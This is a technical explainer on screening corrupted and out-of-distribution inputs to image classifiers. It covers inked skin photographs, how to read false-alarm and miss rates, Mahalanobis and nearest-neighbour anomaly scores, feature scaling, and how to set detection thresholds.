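# Screening corrupted and out-of-distribution inputs before a classifier acts on them, and the cost of false alarms

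## What an input screen does and what counts as a false alarm

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers train it on labelled examples, and its accuracy on new inputs depends on how closely they resemble those examples. In use, inputs often differ from the training examples, for example when a lens gets dirty, a sensor breaks, or somebody photographs an object that belongs to no class on the list. The classifier still assigns these inputs to one of its classes because it has no other possible output.

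An input screen is a test that runs on each input before anyone uses the classifier's answer. It compares the input with data known to be good and flags it if it looks unusual. Most research on the problem is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An out-of-distribution input is one that comes from a different source than the training data. A screen can miss a damaged photograph, or it can raise a false alarm by holding back a good one, which denies the user an answer that was probably right.

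### A photograph with ink on it

Doctors mark skin with ink to show the site of a biopsy, and the ink ends up in the photographs. In the 12,563 clinical images in *Global Saliency* (2019), ink appears beside 48% of nevi (ordinary moles), 58% of melanomas and 76% of actinic keratoses (patches of sun-damaged skin). A classifier trained on such a collection can pick up ink as a clue to the diagnosis, while one trained without ink has no chance to learn to ignore it. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks to separate malignant from benign lesions using 25,266 skin images free of ink, rulers and colour charts. The networks' accuracy was 20 percentage points lower on images with purple ink and 9 points lower on images with black ink.

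The classifier's output does not show this. Its last layer computes one number per class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to one. The largest share is the classifier's confidence. With two classes, the share for "malignant" is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the number for "malignant" minus the number for "benign". A difference of 3 gives a confidence of 95%, whether the lesion or the ink produced it. There is no share for "neither" or "unreadable". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that confidently labels an aeroplane because the aeroplane happens to have some feature that separates cats from dogs.

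Strange marks in an image do not always lower a classifier's confidence. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) tested this with rulers, which are also common in skin photographs. They trained networks on images without rulers, then compared held-out images of the same kind with 250 images that showed a ruler. When one image was drawn at random from each group, the ruler image had the lower confidence 49.3% of the time, about the same as chance. A distance computed from the network's internal values placed the ruler image further from the training data in 76.9% of pairs. Anthony and Kamnitsas offer two possible explanations for the high confidence. A ruler may resemble a pattern of light and dark that went with one diagnosis in training, and there is a theoretical result that networks of this common type give high confidence to images far from their training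 data. The internal distance is far from perfect, but it uses information that is missing from the network's final output.

### From input to decision

A screen built on such a distance starts from the features, the vector of internal values that the network computes from an input, usually taken just before its final layer. In ResNet-18, a small image network used in many of these experiments, that vector has 512 entries. The screen uses the features to compute an anomaly score, a single number that is larger when the input lies further from the clean reference data. It flags an input x if the score s(x) is above a threshold t and passes it otherwise. Some papers, including both of the skin-image studies above, reverse the sign of the score, so normal inputs score high and the screen flags whatever falls below the threshold.

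If an input passes the screen, the classifier's answer stands. If the input is flagged, the operator can reject it, which means withholding the answer and asking for a new photograph or a doctor's opinion. The operator can also repair it by estimating what the damaged values would have been, here the skin under the ink, and classifying the restored image. Replacing values in this way is called imputation.

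The score shows how unusual an input is but not why, and the reason matters for what the operator should do next.

### Damaged inputs and unknown classes

A corrupted input belongs to one of the classifier's classes, but something such as noise, blur, a covering object or a faulty sensor has damaged its measured values. The inked photograph of a mole is an example. A corrupted input still has a correct label, which the classifier may or may not predict.

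Both outcomes appear in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), which tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe on images of 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, photographed with and without violet surgical ink. Without ink, the network classified 112 of the 130 correctly. With ink, it classified 72 correctly. It identified all 23 melanomas, one more than before, but only 49 of the moles, down from 90. The ink raised the melanoma scores across the set, so the network probably identified the extra melanoma because of the ink rather than the lesion itself.

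The researchers suspected that the network had learned to associate ink with cancer from inked melanomas in its training images. If so, a screen that used the same images as its reference might well have passed the marked photographs, because a screen can only treat something as unusual if its reference data mostly lack it.

An anomaly score can also change a lot while the classifier's answer stays the same. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the network still recognised the ostrich, with 98% confidence. The anomaly score ViM had ranked the original photograph as more normal than 99% of a set of images from unknown classes, but it ranked the zoomed version as more normal than 61.6% of them.

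A new-class input belongs to none of the classes the classifier knows, so any class it names is wrong, and repairing the pixels doesn't help. According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, 2,047 of the 8,238 test images in a 2019 skin-lesion competition fell into an "unknown" category with no examples in the training set. A classifier that always names one of the eight diagnoses it was trained on could therefore be right on at most 75% of the test set. Combalia et al. (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, found that the competition's top 25 algorithms classified 47.1% of the images from untrained categories as malignant, which in a clinic would mean many unnecessary biopsies.

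Researchers call the two kinds of change covariate shift and semantic shift. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), differs between training and use, but p(y | x), the probability of label y given input x, stays the same. In a semantic shift, the inputs come from classes that were absent in training. Corrupted inputs are usually classed as covariate shift, and inputs from new classes as semantic shift.

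Heavy damage only loosely fits the definition of covariate shift, in which p(y | x) stays the same. If ink covers the whole lesion, the patient's diagnosis is unchanged, but nobody could read it from the picture, so p(y | x) has in effect changed too. Anthony and colleagues use this point to argue against the view that a good classifier should handle every covariate shift and the screen should catch only new classes. A photograph can also have both kinds of shift, such as an unfamiliar disease with ink beside it.

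### The two errors and the threshold between them

A clean input comes from the same source as the reference data and is undamaged. Any other input, whether corrupted or from a new class, is a bad input. The screen can pass or flag either kind, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are for a hypothetical screen that examined 1,000 clean photographs and 1,000 inked ones.

| | Screen passes it | Screen flags it |
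|---|---|---|
| Clean input | correct pass: 950 | false alarm: 50 |
| Bad input | miss: 249 | detection: 751 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that the screen flags, here 50 / 1,000 = 5%. The miss rate is the share of bad inputs that it lets through, here 249 / 1,000 or about 25%, and the detection rate is one minus the miss rate, about 75%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so none of them depends on how many bad inputs arrive, although the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on that number.

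Suppose that anomaly scores follow a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 1 for clean photographs, and one with mean 13 and standard deviation 2 for inked photographs. The counts in the table come from a threshold of 11.64. Raising it to 13 cuts false alarms to about 1 per thousand clean photographs but lets half of the inked ones through. At a threshold of 11, the screen flags 16% of the clean photographs and misses 16% of the inked ones. At 10, it misses only 7% of the inked photographs but flags half of the clean ones. Wherever the two sets of scores overlap, moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other, so lowering both requires a score that better separates clean from inked photographs.

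To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers often plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. This gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and they report the area under it, the AUROC. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad input has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The percentages of pairs in the ruler experiment were AUROCs. For the invented screen, the difference between an inked and a clean score has mean 3 and variance 1 + 4 = 5, and the chance that it is positive is the normal probability below 3/√5, or 0.91. The AUROC covers the whole curve, including thresholds that no clinic would accept, so a high value doesn't guarantee good detection at an acceptable threshold. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the same screen misses a quarter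 of the inked photographs.

### Which input is the "positive"

Many papers on out-of-distribution detection call the clean input the "positive", while readers from medicine or security will expect a positive to be an alarm. The confusion matters most for a very common measure, the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", written FPR95 or FPR@95. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that the test labels positive, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it labels positive. Both rates therefore depend on which inputs are called positive.

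| | If clean inputs are "positive" | If bad inputs are "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input, passed | true positive | true negative |
| Clean input, flagged | false negative | false positive |
| Bad input, passed | false positive | false negative |
| Bad input, flagged | true negative | true positive |
| FPR95 | miss rate when the false-alarm rate is 5% | false-alarm rate when the miss rate is 5% |

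Papers differ on whether clean or out-of-distribution inputs count as positive, sometimes within one project. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for comparing detection methods, treated clean inputs as positive, but the next version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), treated out-of-distribution inputs as positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) reviewed earlier papers and found that they cite one another while switching between the two meanings "without explicit clarification". *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) also treat clean inputs as positive.

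The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) correctly defines FPR@95 as the proportion of out-of-distribution samples mistaken for in-distribution ones, but then describes it as a guide to the model's tendency towards "false alarms". This wording can mislead because those samples are misses in the four-cell table, meaning the screen raised no alarm.

The meaning of an FPR95 figure depends on whether a paper treats clean or bad inputs as positive. Suppose a paper treats clean inputs as positive and reports an FPR95 of 25%. The screen passes 950 of every 1,000 clean photographs, so its false-alarm rate is 5%. It also passes 250 of every 1,000 bad photographs, so its miss rate is 25% and its detection rate is 75%. If the paper had treated bad inputs as positive, the same 25% would mean that the screen flags 250 of every 1,000 clean photographs and passes only 50 of every 1,000 bad ones.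 A clinic that confused the two conventions would misjudge the number of good photographs it had to retake by a factor of five.

A reader also cannot convert one kind of FPR95 into the other without more data, because they describe the screen at different thresholds. The invented screen has an FPR95 of 25% with clean inputs as positive. Catching 95% of the inked photographs requires a threshold of 9.71, which also flags 61% of the clean ones, so the FPR95 is 61% with bad inputs as positive. The AUROC is 0.91 under both conventions, provided that the score is reversed when the labels are swapped.

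Papers also disagree about which inputs should pass. Zhang and colleagues count a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still the right answer, whereas Anthony and colleagues count an inked lesion as out-of-distribution. In work on failure detection, an input should pass if the classifier labels it correctly. Suppose a screen whose reference data contain no ink flags all 130 marked lesions in the surgical-ink experiment. If the screen is meant to catch damaged images, all 130 flags are detections, but if it is meant to catch new classes, they are all false alarms. If it is meant to catch the classifier's errors, 58 are detections and 72 are false alarms.

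From here on, "false alarm" means a clean input that the screen flags, regardless of which class a paper calls positive. If the screen flags a photograph with ink on it, that counts as a detection, even if the classifier would have classified the photograph correctly. Whether flagging it was worth losing the classifier's answer is a separate question about rejection.

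## Choosing the features and the distance

To build an anomaly score, an engineer has to choose features and a distance measure. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points, relative to the cloud's spread in that direction. In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed using it to test for unusual inputs to neural networks. Their test works on any trained classifier without retraining.

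### The Mahalanobis score step by step

The engineer first runs N clean, labelled images through the network and records each image's feature vector z. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) compares the requirements of several detection methods. The Mahalanobis score needs clean, labelled data but has no settings to tune.

For each class c, which has N_c images, the average of the feature vectors gives the class mean:

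μ_c = (sum of z over the images of class c) / N_c

The engineer then subtracts from every feature vector the mean of its own class and computes one covariance matrix from the remainders:

Σ = (sum of (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ over all images) / N

The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of each feature, and the other entries show how pairs of features vary together. All classes share this matrix because there are rarely enough images in a single class to estimate a separate one. With 512 features, a covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries.

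For a new input x with features z, the engineer computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest as the anomaly score:

d_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

s(x) = the smallest d_c(z) over all classes

Suppose there are only two features and one class, with its mean at (0, 0). The horizontal feature has variance 4, the vertical feature has variance 0.25, and they are uncorrelated. The score is the squared horizontal value divided by 4 plus the squared vertical value divided by 0.25. The point (3, 0) scores 9 / 4 = 2.25, and the point (0, 1.5) scores 2.25 / 0.25 = 9. By ordinary distance, (0, 1.5) is half as far from the mean, but it is 3 standard deviations away, while (3, 0) is 1.5 away. It is the more unusual point because clean images rarely vary that much vertically.

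When features are correlated, the same calculation applies along rotated axes, the perpendicular directions in which the covariance matrix shows no correlation. If λ_j is the variance along direction j and l_j is the input's deviation from the class mean in that direction, the squared distance is the sum of l_j² / λ_j over all directions. Even a small deviation can therefore add a lot to the squared distance if clean images vary little in that direction.

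Some versions use the distances to the class means differently. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), which looks for abnormal tissue in microscope images, measures only the distance to the mean of the predicted class, so that each class can have its own threshold. This can catch an image that the classifier assigns to one class but that lies close to the mean of another. *MahaVar* (2026) also uses the variance of the distances to all the class means. A clean image should lie close to one mean and far from the rest, which makes that variance large.

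### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

One mean per class and one shared matrix describe the data well if every class forms a cloud of the same elliptical shape, as normally distributed features with equal covariance would. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the features of each class for normality, and the features failed the test. Their method assumes no particular shape. It stores the feature vector of every reference image and measures how far a new input lies from its nearest neighbours.

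The engineer divides each reference vector by its length, ‖z‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and stores the result. For a new image, the screen scales the feature vector in the same way, computes its Euclidean distance to every stored vector, and uses the k-th smallest distance as the anomaly score. With k = 1, a single odd image in the reference set is enough to give a similar bad image a low score, so k is usually larger. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000. They chose 50 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes, and 200 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

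The two-feature example shows how k can change which input ranks as stranger. Four reference points at (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5), (−2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5) have mean (0, 0), variances 4 and 0.25 and no correlation, as before. Without scaling to unit length, the second-nearest reference point is 1.12 away from (3, 0) and 2.24 away from (0, 1.5), so k = 2 ranks (0, 1.5) as stranger, as the Mahalanobis score does. With k = 3 the distances are 5.02 and 2.83 and the order reverses, because the third neighbour of (3, 0) is on the far side of the cloud. With thousands of reference images, distances change more smoothly as k grows, but a k larger than the local group of similar images has the same effect.

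Dropping the assumption about shape requires more storage and computation. For CIFAR-10 and a network with 512 features, the nearest-neighbour screen stores 25.6 million numbers, or about 100 megabytes at four bytes each. ImageNet, the standard large collection, has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. With 1,024 features per image, the stored vectors take over 4 gigabytes, and comparing a new image with all of them takes about a billion multiplications. The Mahalanobis score needs only the 1,000 class means and the matrix, which take about 8 megabytes, and roughly 2 million multiplications per image. Approximate search software makes the nearest-neighbour calculation much faster. Sun and colleagues cite a library that searches billions of stored images in milliseconds.

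They compared the two scores on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using five sets of images from other sources. At a threshold that flags 5% of clean images, the nearest-neighbour score missed 29% of the images from other sources on average, and the Mahalanobis score missed 38%. All miss rates from here on are at this 5% false-alarm rate. The Mahalanobis score did better on photographs of house numbers, missing 9% against 28% for nearest neighbours, but much worse on photographs of places, missing 84% against 48%.

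Both scores improved when Sun and colleagues trained the network with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of images from the same class. Average miss rates fell to 11% for nearest neighbours and 17% for the Mahalanobis score. They also found that the nearest-neighbour distance performs poorly on the raw features of an ordinary classifier and that scaling the features to unit length is essential.

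### The relative Mahalanobis score

A classifier trained on animals and vehicles should find a house number easier to recognise as foreign than an unfamiliar animal. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found that the Mahalanobis score works well on such distant classes but often fails on similar ones, which researchers call near-OOD inputs. Their fix is to subtract a second distance. The engineer ignores the class labels, computes the mean μ_0 and covariance Σ_0 of all the reference features together, and takes

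r_c(z) = d_c(z) − d_0(z), where d_0(z) = (z − μ_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (z − μ_0)

The anomaly score is the smallest r_c(z). Apart from constants, r_c(z) compares how probable the features are under class c's normal distribution with how probable they are under a single distribution for all the data.

Suppose the earlier example has a second class of the same size and shape, with its mean at (0, 3). The mean of all the data is then (0, 1.5). The horizontal variance is still 4, but the vertical variance rises to 0.25 + 1.5² = 2.5 because the class means differ in that direction. The point (0, 1.5), halfway between the classes, has a relative score of 9 − 0 = 9. The point (3, 0) has a relative score of 2.25 − 3.15 = −0.9. Its horizontal deviation contributes 2.25 to both distances, so it cancels out.

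Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, which has different but similar classes. The CIFAR-10 images stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance. They looked like clean images in the remaining directions, but there were so many of these that their sum obscured the useful signal. The relative score brought their contribution close to zero and raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. In a simulation where known and unknown classes differed in only one direction, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 1.

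The benefit of the relative score depends on the network's training. With BERT, a language network pre-trained on general text, it raised the AUROC for spotting unfamiliar customer requests from 0.75 to 0.92. After the researchers trained BERT further on the known requests (fine-tuning), the AUROC was 0.98 with either score. They suggest that fine-tuning removes features that do not help separate the classes, leaving little for the subtraction to cancel.

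The low-variance directions are sometimes useful. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, recomputed the Mahalanobis score using only some of the directions. One vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, had its lowest miss rate when the score used mainly low-variance directions. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) keeps the Mahalanobis distance but adjusts its covariance matrix. On ResNet-18, this raised the average AUROC for similar new classes from 0.69 to 0.80, and it also improved the relative score.

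The cancellation is also a risk for a screen that has to catch damaged images. In the two-class example, the point (10, 0) lies five standard deviations from the nearest class mean and has a Mahalanobis score of 25. But its relative score is −0.9, the same as that of a point at the class mean. The screen could therefore miss a fault that pushes features in a direction unrelated to the classes.

### Which layers to use

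Every layer of a network produces values that could serve as features. Early layers respond to local patterns such as edges and colours, while the last layers mostly keep what helps separate the classes. Noise or blur may show up clearly in an early layer and fade by the last, and some damage leaves no trace in the final features. Lee and colleagues combined Mahalanobis distances from several layers. Müller and Hein (2025) report in *Mahalanobis++* that researchers have since switched to using only the features just before the final layer.

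Distances from different layers are hard to combine because the layers vary in number of features and in spread, so a distance of 500 may be ordinary in one layer and extreme in another. Lee and colleagues used a weighted sum and learned the weights from examples of bad inputs. In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2021), Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues objected that methods trained on known anomalies often fail on new kinds. They proposed a procedure that needs only clean, labelled images that the classifier did not see in training.

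Their procedure computes a test statistic at each layer, a number that grows as the input departs from clean data. The statistic can be a Mahalanobis distance, but they propose one based on the classes of the input's nearest neighbours. The procedure then converts each statistic into a p-value, roughly the share of clean inputs with a statistic at least as large. For clean inputs, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every layer, so they can be compared across layers. The procedure combines them into one anomaly score.

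Fisher's method combines p-values by summing −2 ln p. Suppose an input has a p-value of 0.1 at each of five layers. No single layer would raise an alarm at a 5% false-alarm rate, but the sum is 23.0, which only about 1% of clean inputs would reach if the layers were independent. The layers are dependent because each computes its values from those of earlier layers, so the operator should measure the real false-alarm rate by running clean images through the whole procedure.

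Raghuram and colleagues compute a statistic at each layer for the predicted class and for every class that might be the true one. With 1,000 classes and 20 layers, that makes 20,020 statistics per image. The procedure can also test pairs of layers to catch unusual combinations of values, but they made this optional because the number of pairs becomes impractical beyond a few tens of layers.

### Why the length of the feature vector matters

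The Mahalanobis score works much better on some networks than on others, and the differences do not follow classification accuracy. Müller and Hein compared two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet, checked by hand to remove any ImageNet objects. SwinV2-B classifies 87.1% of ImageNet test images correctly, but with the Mahalanobis score it missed 58.2% of the NINCO images. A vision transformer trained with the augreg recipe is less accurate, at 84.5%, but missed only 31.3%.

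Müller and Hein traced the difference to the score's two assumptions, that the features of each class follow a normal distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. In a normal distribution with 1,024 features, as in SwinV2-B, feature vectors within a class should have nearly equal lengths, because the random variation of so many features averages out. Müller and Hein simulated features from the fitted means and covariance and compared them with the real ones. The real lengths varied far more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were much more common than in a normal distribution.

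The assumption of equal covariance also failed. On a measure of how much the variances of individual classes differ from the shared ones, where 0 means perfect agreement, SwinV2-B scored 0.26 and the augreg transformer 0.05. The augreg network nearly satisfies both assumptions, which would explain why the Mahalanobis score works well for it.

When feature vectors vary in length, the shared covariance is inflated, which makes short vectors look typical. Suppose a class has its mean at (10, 0), with a standard deviation of 5 horizontally, because lengths vary a lot, and 0.5 vertically. A blank image has small features, at (1, 0.5), so its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 9² / 5² + 0.5² / 0.5² = 4.24. A threshold of 5.99 flags 5% of normally distributed points in two dimensions, so the blank image passes, even though its direction is 27 degrees away from that of the class mean.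 The angle is only about 3 degrees for a clean image of average length whose vertical value is one standard deviation from the mean.

Müller and Hein found this effect in SwinV2-B by multiplying the features of the NINCO images by a constant and leaving the clean images unchanged. The screen caught every NINCO image when they doubled the features, and missed every one when they halved them or set them to zero. A black or single-colour image has little variation for the network to respond to, so it often produces small features and passes for the same reason. This is a serious gap for a camera screen, because a covered lens or a dead sensor can produce such an image.

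### Scaling features to unit length

Müller and Hein's fix, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length, so that only the vector's direction affects the distance. The engineer computes the class means and the covariance matrix from the scaled reference vectors, and the screen scales each new vector before measuring its distance. In SwinV2-B, the scaled features were closer to a normal distribution, and the measure of disagreement between class variances fell from 0.26 to 0.12.

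They tested the scaling on 44 publicly available ImageNet networks and five sets of images from other classes. It lowered the average miss rate on 41 of the networks. On NINCO, one of the five sets, SwinV2-B's miss rate fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. ConvNeXtV2-L reached the lowest miss rate, 18.4%, down from 34.6%. The augreg transformer's miss rate rose from 31.3% to 35.7%. Its feature lengths already varied little, so scaling had little to correct and may have discarded useful information.

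Scaling also helped with artificial noise and plain images. Müller and Hein tested 17 such sets and counted a failure whenever the screen missed at least 10% of a set's images. The unscaled score failed on 10 sets with SwinV2 and on 14 with a transformer pre-trained with CLIP, a method that learns from images and their captions. The scaled score did not fail on any set with either network.

Scaling the features also spread false alarms more evenly across classes. The clean images that SwinV2-B's screen flagged came from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with unscaled features and 728 with scaled features, at an overall false-alarm rate of 5% in both cases. If each class had 50 test images, as in the standard ImageNet validation set, and every image had the same 5% chance of a false alarm, about 920 classes would have at least one. Even with scaling, then, users who photograph certain kinds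 of objects would lose good answers to false alarms more often than other users.

### How the scores compare across networks

The table shows average miss rates from two studies. Müller and Hein tested 44 networks of many types, and Janiak and colleagues tested 12 vision transformers. Both used the same five sets of images from outside ImageNet, including NINCO. In the first row, the score is the classifier's own confidence.

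| Score | 44 networks, five sets | 44 networks, NINCO only | 12 transformers, five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 58.9% | 52.7% |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 48.9% | 61.5% | 40.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 53.8% | 37.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 49.2% | 37.2% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 34.9% | 42.9% | 36.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 38.9% | 43.2% | 36.1% |

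The Mahalanobis score with unit-length features has the lowest average in every column, but Janiak and colleagues found a much smaller gain from scaling than Müller and Hein did (1.2 percentage points compared with 7.6). The choice of networks explains only part of the gap. Both studies included the transformer DeiT3 in a version pre-trained on a larger set of images, and scaling lowered its miss rate by 7.3 points in one study and 2.0 in the other. Differences in the exact network files or in how the researchers estimated the covariance may be responsible.

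Janiak and colleagues divide each feature vector by its length raised to a power β. Setting β = 1 divides by the full length and gives a vector of unit length, while β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged. With β = 0.5, a vector of length 100 ends up with length 10. They found that the best β varied widely between networks and between sets of bad images. It was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length.

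An engineer usually has no examples of the bad inputs the classifier will meet, so they choose β from clean data. The rule multiplies an estimate of how many directions the features vary in locally by a measure of how steeply the within-class variances fall from largest to smallest, then picks the β where this product has its clearest peak or trough. Choosing β this way lowered the average miss rate by a further 0.7 points, to 35.3%, which is a small gain for the extra work.

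The relative score lowers the average miss rate but does not help on distant classes. Across Müller and Hein's 44 networks, it reduced the miss rate on the two sets most similar to ImageNet from 62.5% to 58.8%. Their averages imply that it did not help on the three more distant sets, where the miss rate went from about 29% to about 30%. On ResNet-50, a widely used older network, the relative score cut misses on the similar sets from 75.5% to 64.6% but nearly doubled them on the distant sets, from 32.2% to 61.2%. This fits the risk in the two-class example, where subtracting the overall distance removed the evidence that an input was far from everything.

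On smaller collections of images, scores other than the Mahalanobis score often work better. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two similar collections. Scaling the feature vectors to unit length improved the Mahalanobis score in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13, an older convolutional network, and in 61% on a fine-tuned vision transformer, but the scaled score was rarely among the best. On VGG-13, the best scores for detecting new classes similar to the training classes used the numbers that the network computes for each class before the softmax. On the transformer, the leading scores often measured how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the clean data. On ImageNet networks, however, the scaled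 Mahalanobis score was the best more often than any other, in 34% of comparisons, against 6% for the unscaled one.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which scores would work well for a network from the geometry of its features on clean data. Their predictor was trained on VGG-13 and worked well on ResNet-18, a similar type of network. On 47 ImageNet networks, it did about as well as a random shortlist of the same size. For now, an engineer with a new type of network has to test the candidate scores instead of relying on such a predictor.

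For a large ImageNet-type classifier, the scaled Mahalanobis score is a sensible default. Scaling is likely to help if the lengths of the feature vectors, measured on clean images, vary strongly within and between classes. If the lengths are nearly constant, as in the augreg transformer, the unscaled score may be better. The relative score is worth testing when the main worry is new classes that resemble the known ones, especially on a pre-trained network without fine-tuning. With a small network, the comparison should include scores based on its final outputs.

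Almost all of this evidence concerns inputs from new classes. The main exception is the 17 sets of noise and plain images, which are much easier to detect than a photograph with slight blur or a little ink. An engineer who expects damaged inputs should compare the scores on deliberately damaged copies of clean images before trusting a ranking from these benchmarks.

### Time per input and amount of reference data

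When the screen has little time for each input, the Mahalanobis score is clearly a better choice than an exhaustive nearest-neighbour search. Scaling adds almost no computation, and the relative score adds only one more distance. Sun and colleagues report that their nearest-neighbour method runs at a similar speed to its competitors on ImageNet, so with good search software, memory may be a tighter limit than time. Combining many layers takes the most computation, since the screen has to process the features of every layer.

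*COMBOOD* (2026) describes a variant that needs particularly little computation because it computes a Mahalanobis distance from extreme values instead of the full features before the final layer. Its performance on similar new classes "remains far from satisfactory", according to the paper.

The plain Mahalanobis score can't be computed from too few reference images. It requires inverting the covariance matrix, which takes at least as many images as the number of features plus the number of classes. A clinic with 300 clean photographs, two diagnoses and 512 features would need at least 514. The score divides by the variance in each direction of feature space, and with 300 photographs that variance is zero in more than 200 directions.

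A common remedy is to add a small constant to each variance. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) adds 0.00001 after scaling the features to unit length. The constant makes the inversion possible but does not supply the missing information. If the estimated variance in some direction is zero, a deviation of 0.01 in that direction adds 0.01² / 0.00001 = 10 to a new clean photograph's anomaly score, and there may be hundreds of such directions.

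With so few images, the engineer can instead treat the features as independent, which reduces the covariance matrix to 512 variances. The method in *COMBOOD* has a setting that moves between the full matrix and this simplified one. Another option is the nearest-neighbour score, which needs neither labels nor a matrix inversion, though k has to be small when there are few images.

Even when the matrix can be inverted, a small reference set gives new clean images much larger distances than the reference images. Because the engineer computed the matrix from the reference images, their average squared distance to their own class means equals the number of features, here 512. If the features are normally distributed and there are 1,000 reference images in two classes, the expected squared distance of a new clean image is about 1,060, roughly twice as large. With 50,000 reference images, the difference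 shrinks to about 1%. A threshold set from the scores of the 1,000 reference images would therefore flag far more clean inputs than intended, so the engineer has to set it from clean images not used to compute the means or the matrix.

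## Setting the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate

To turn an anomaly score into a screen, the engineer chooses a false-alarm rate, α, and looks for the threshold that produces it. The textbook formula for a threshold on the Mahalanobis distance rarely gives the chosen rate on neural network features. It is more reliable to set the threshold using the scores of clean inputs that were not used to build the score.

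### Why the chi-squared cutoff gives the wrong rate

If the features of a class follow a normal distribution with a known mean and covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a clean input from its class mean follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. The engineer can then set the threshold at the squared distance that a chosen share of clean inputs should exceed. For 512 features and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 566.

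In practice the mean and covariance are estimates. With the 1,000 reference images of the earlier example, new clean images have an average squared distance of about 1,060, so a threshold of 566 would flag nearly all of them. A larger reference set solves that problem, but it doesn't make the features normally distributed. Müller and Hein found that the features of networks such as SwinV2-B have heavy tails, and the threshold for a low false-alarm rate depends on how common extreme values are.

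Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, tested the chi-squared cutoff on a public dataset of industrial inspection photographs. They used two sizes of the EfficientNet network to extract features from photographs of defect-free items, fitted a normal distribution to those features, and counted false alarms on new defect-free items.

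| Target false-alarm rate | Actual rate, EfficientNet-B0 | Actual rate, EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|
| 31.7% | 30.4% | 66.1% |
| 4.6% | 19.3% | 56.0% |
| 0.3% | 13.5% | 44.7% |

With the smaller network, B0, the cutoff gave about the right false-alarm rate for a target of 31.7%, but for a target of 0.3% the actual rate was 13.5%, or 45 times the target. Heavy tails produce this pattern. Too little data also contributed. Rippel and colleagues had already enlarged their small reference sets with altered copies of the images, and without the copies B0's rate at the 0.3% target was 99.8%. With the copies, dropping the directions with the least variance lowered the rate from 13.5% to 5.8%, but it also lowered detection of defects from 80% to 66%.

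Engineers can also train a network so that its features are closer to normally distributed. A training method in *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers* (2023) more than halved the average gap between the squared distances and the chi-squared distribution. This approach requires retraining the classifier, and a smaller average gap doesn't guarantee the chosen false-alarm rate, which depends on the tail of the distribution.

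The threshold can also be too high. Bahi and Masrur (2026), in *GridAnchor*, screened messages between AI agents that run a simulated power grid. One of their comparison methods used a chi-squared threshold that assumes normally distributed measurement noise. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, it flagged only 0.9% of the clean messages. An operator willing to accept 5% false alarms would therefore miss faulty messages that a lower threshold would catch.

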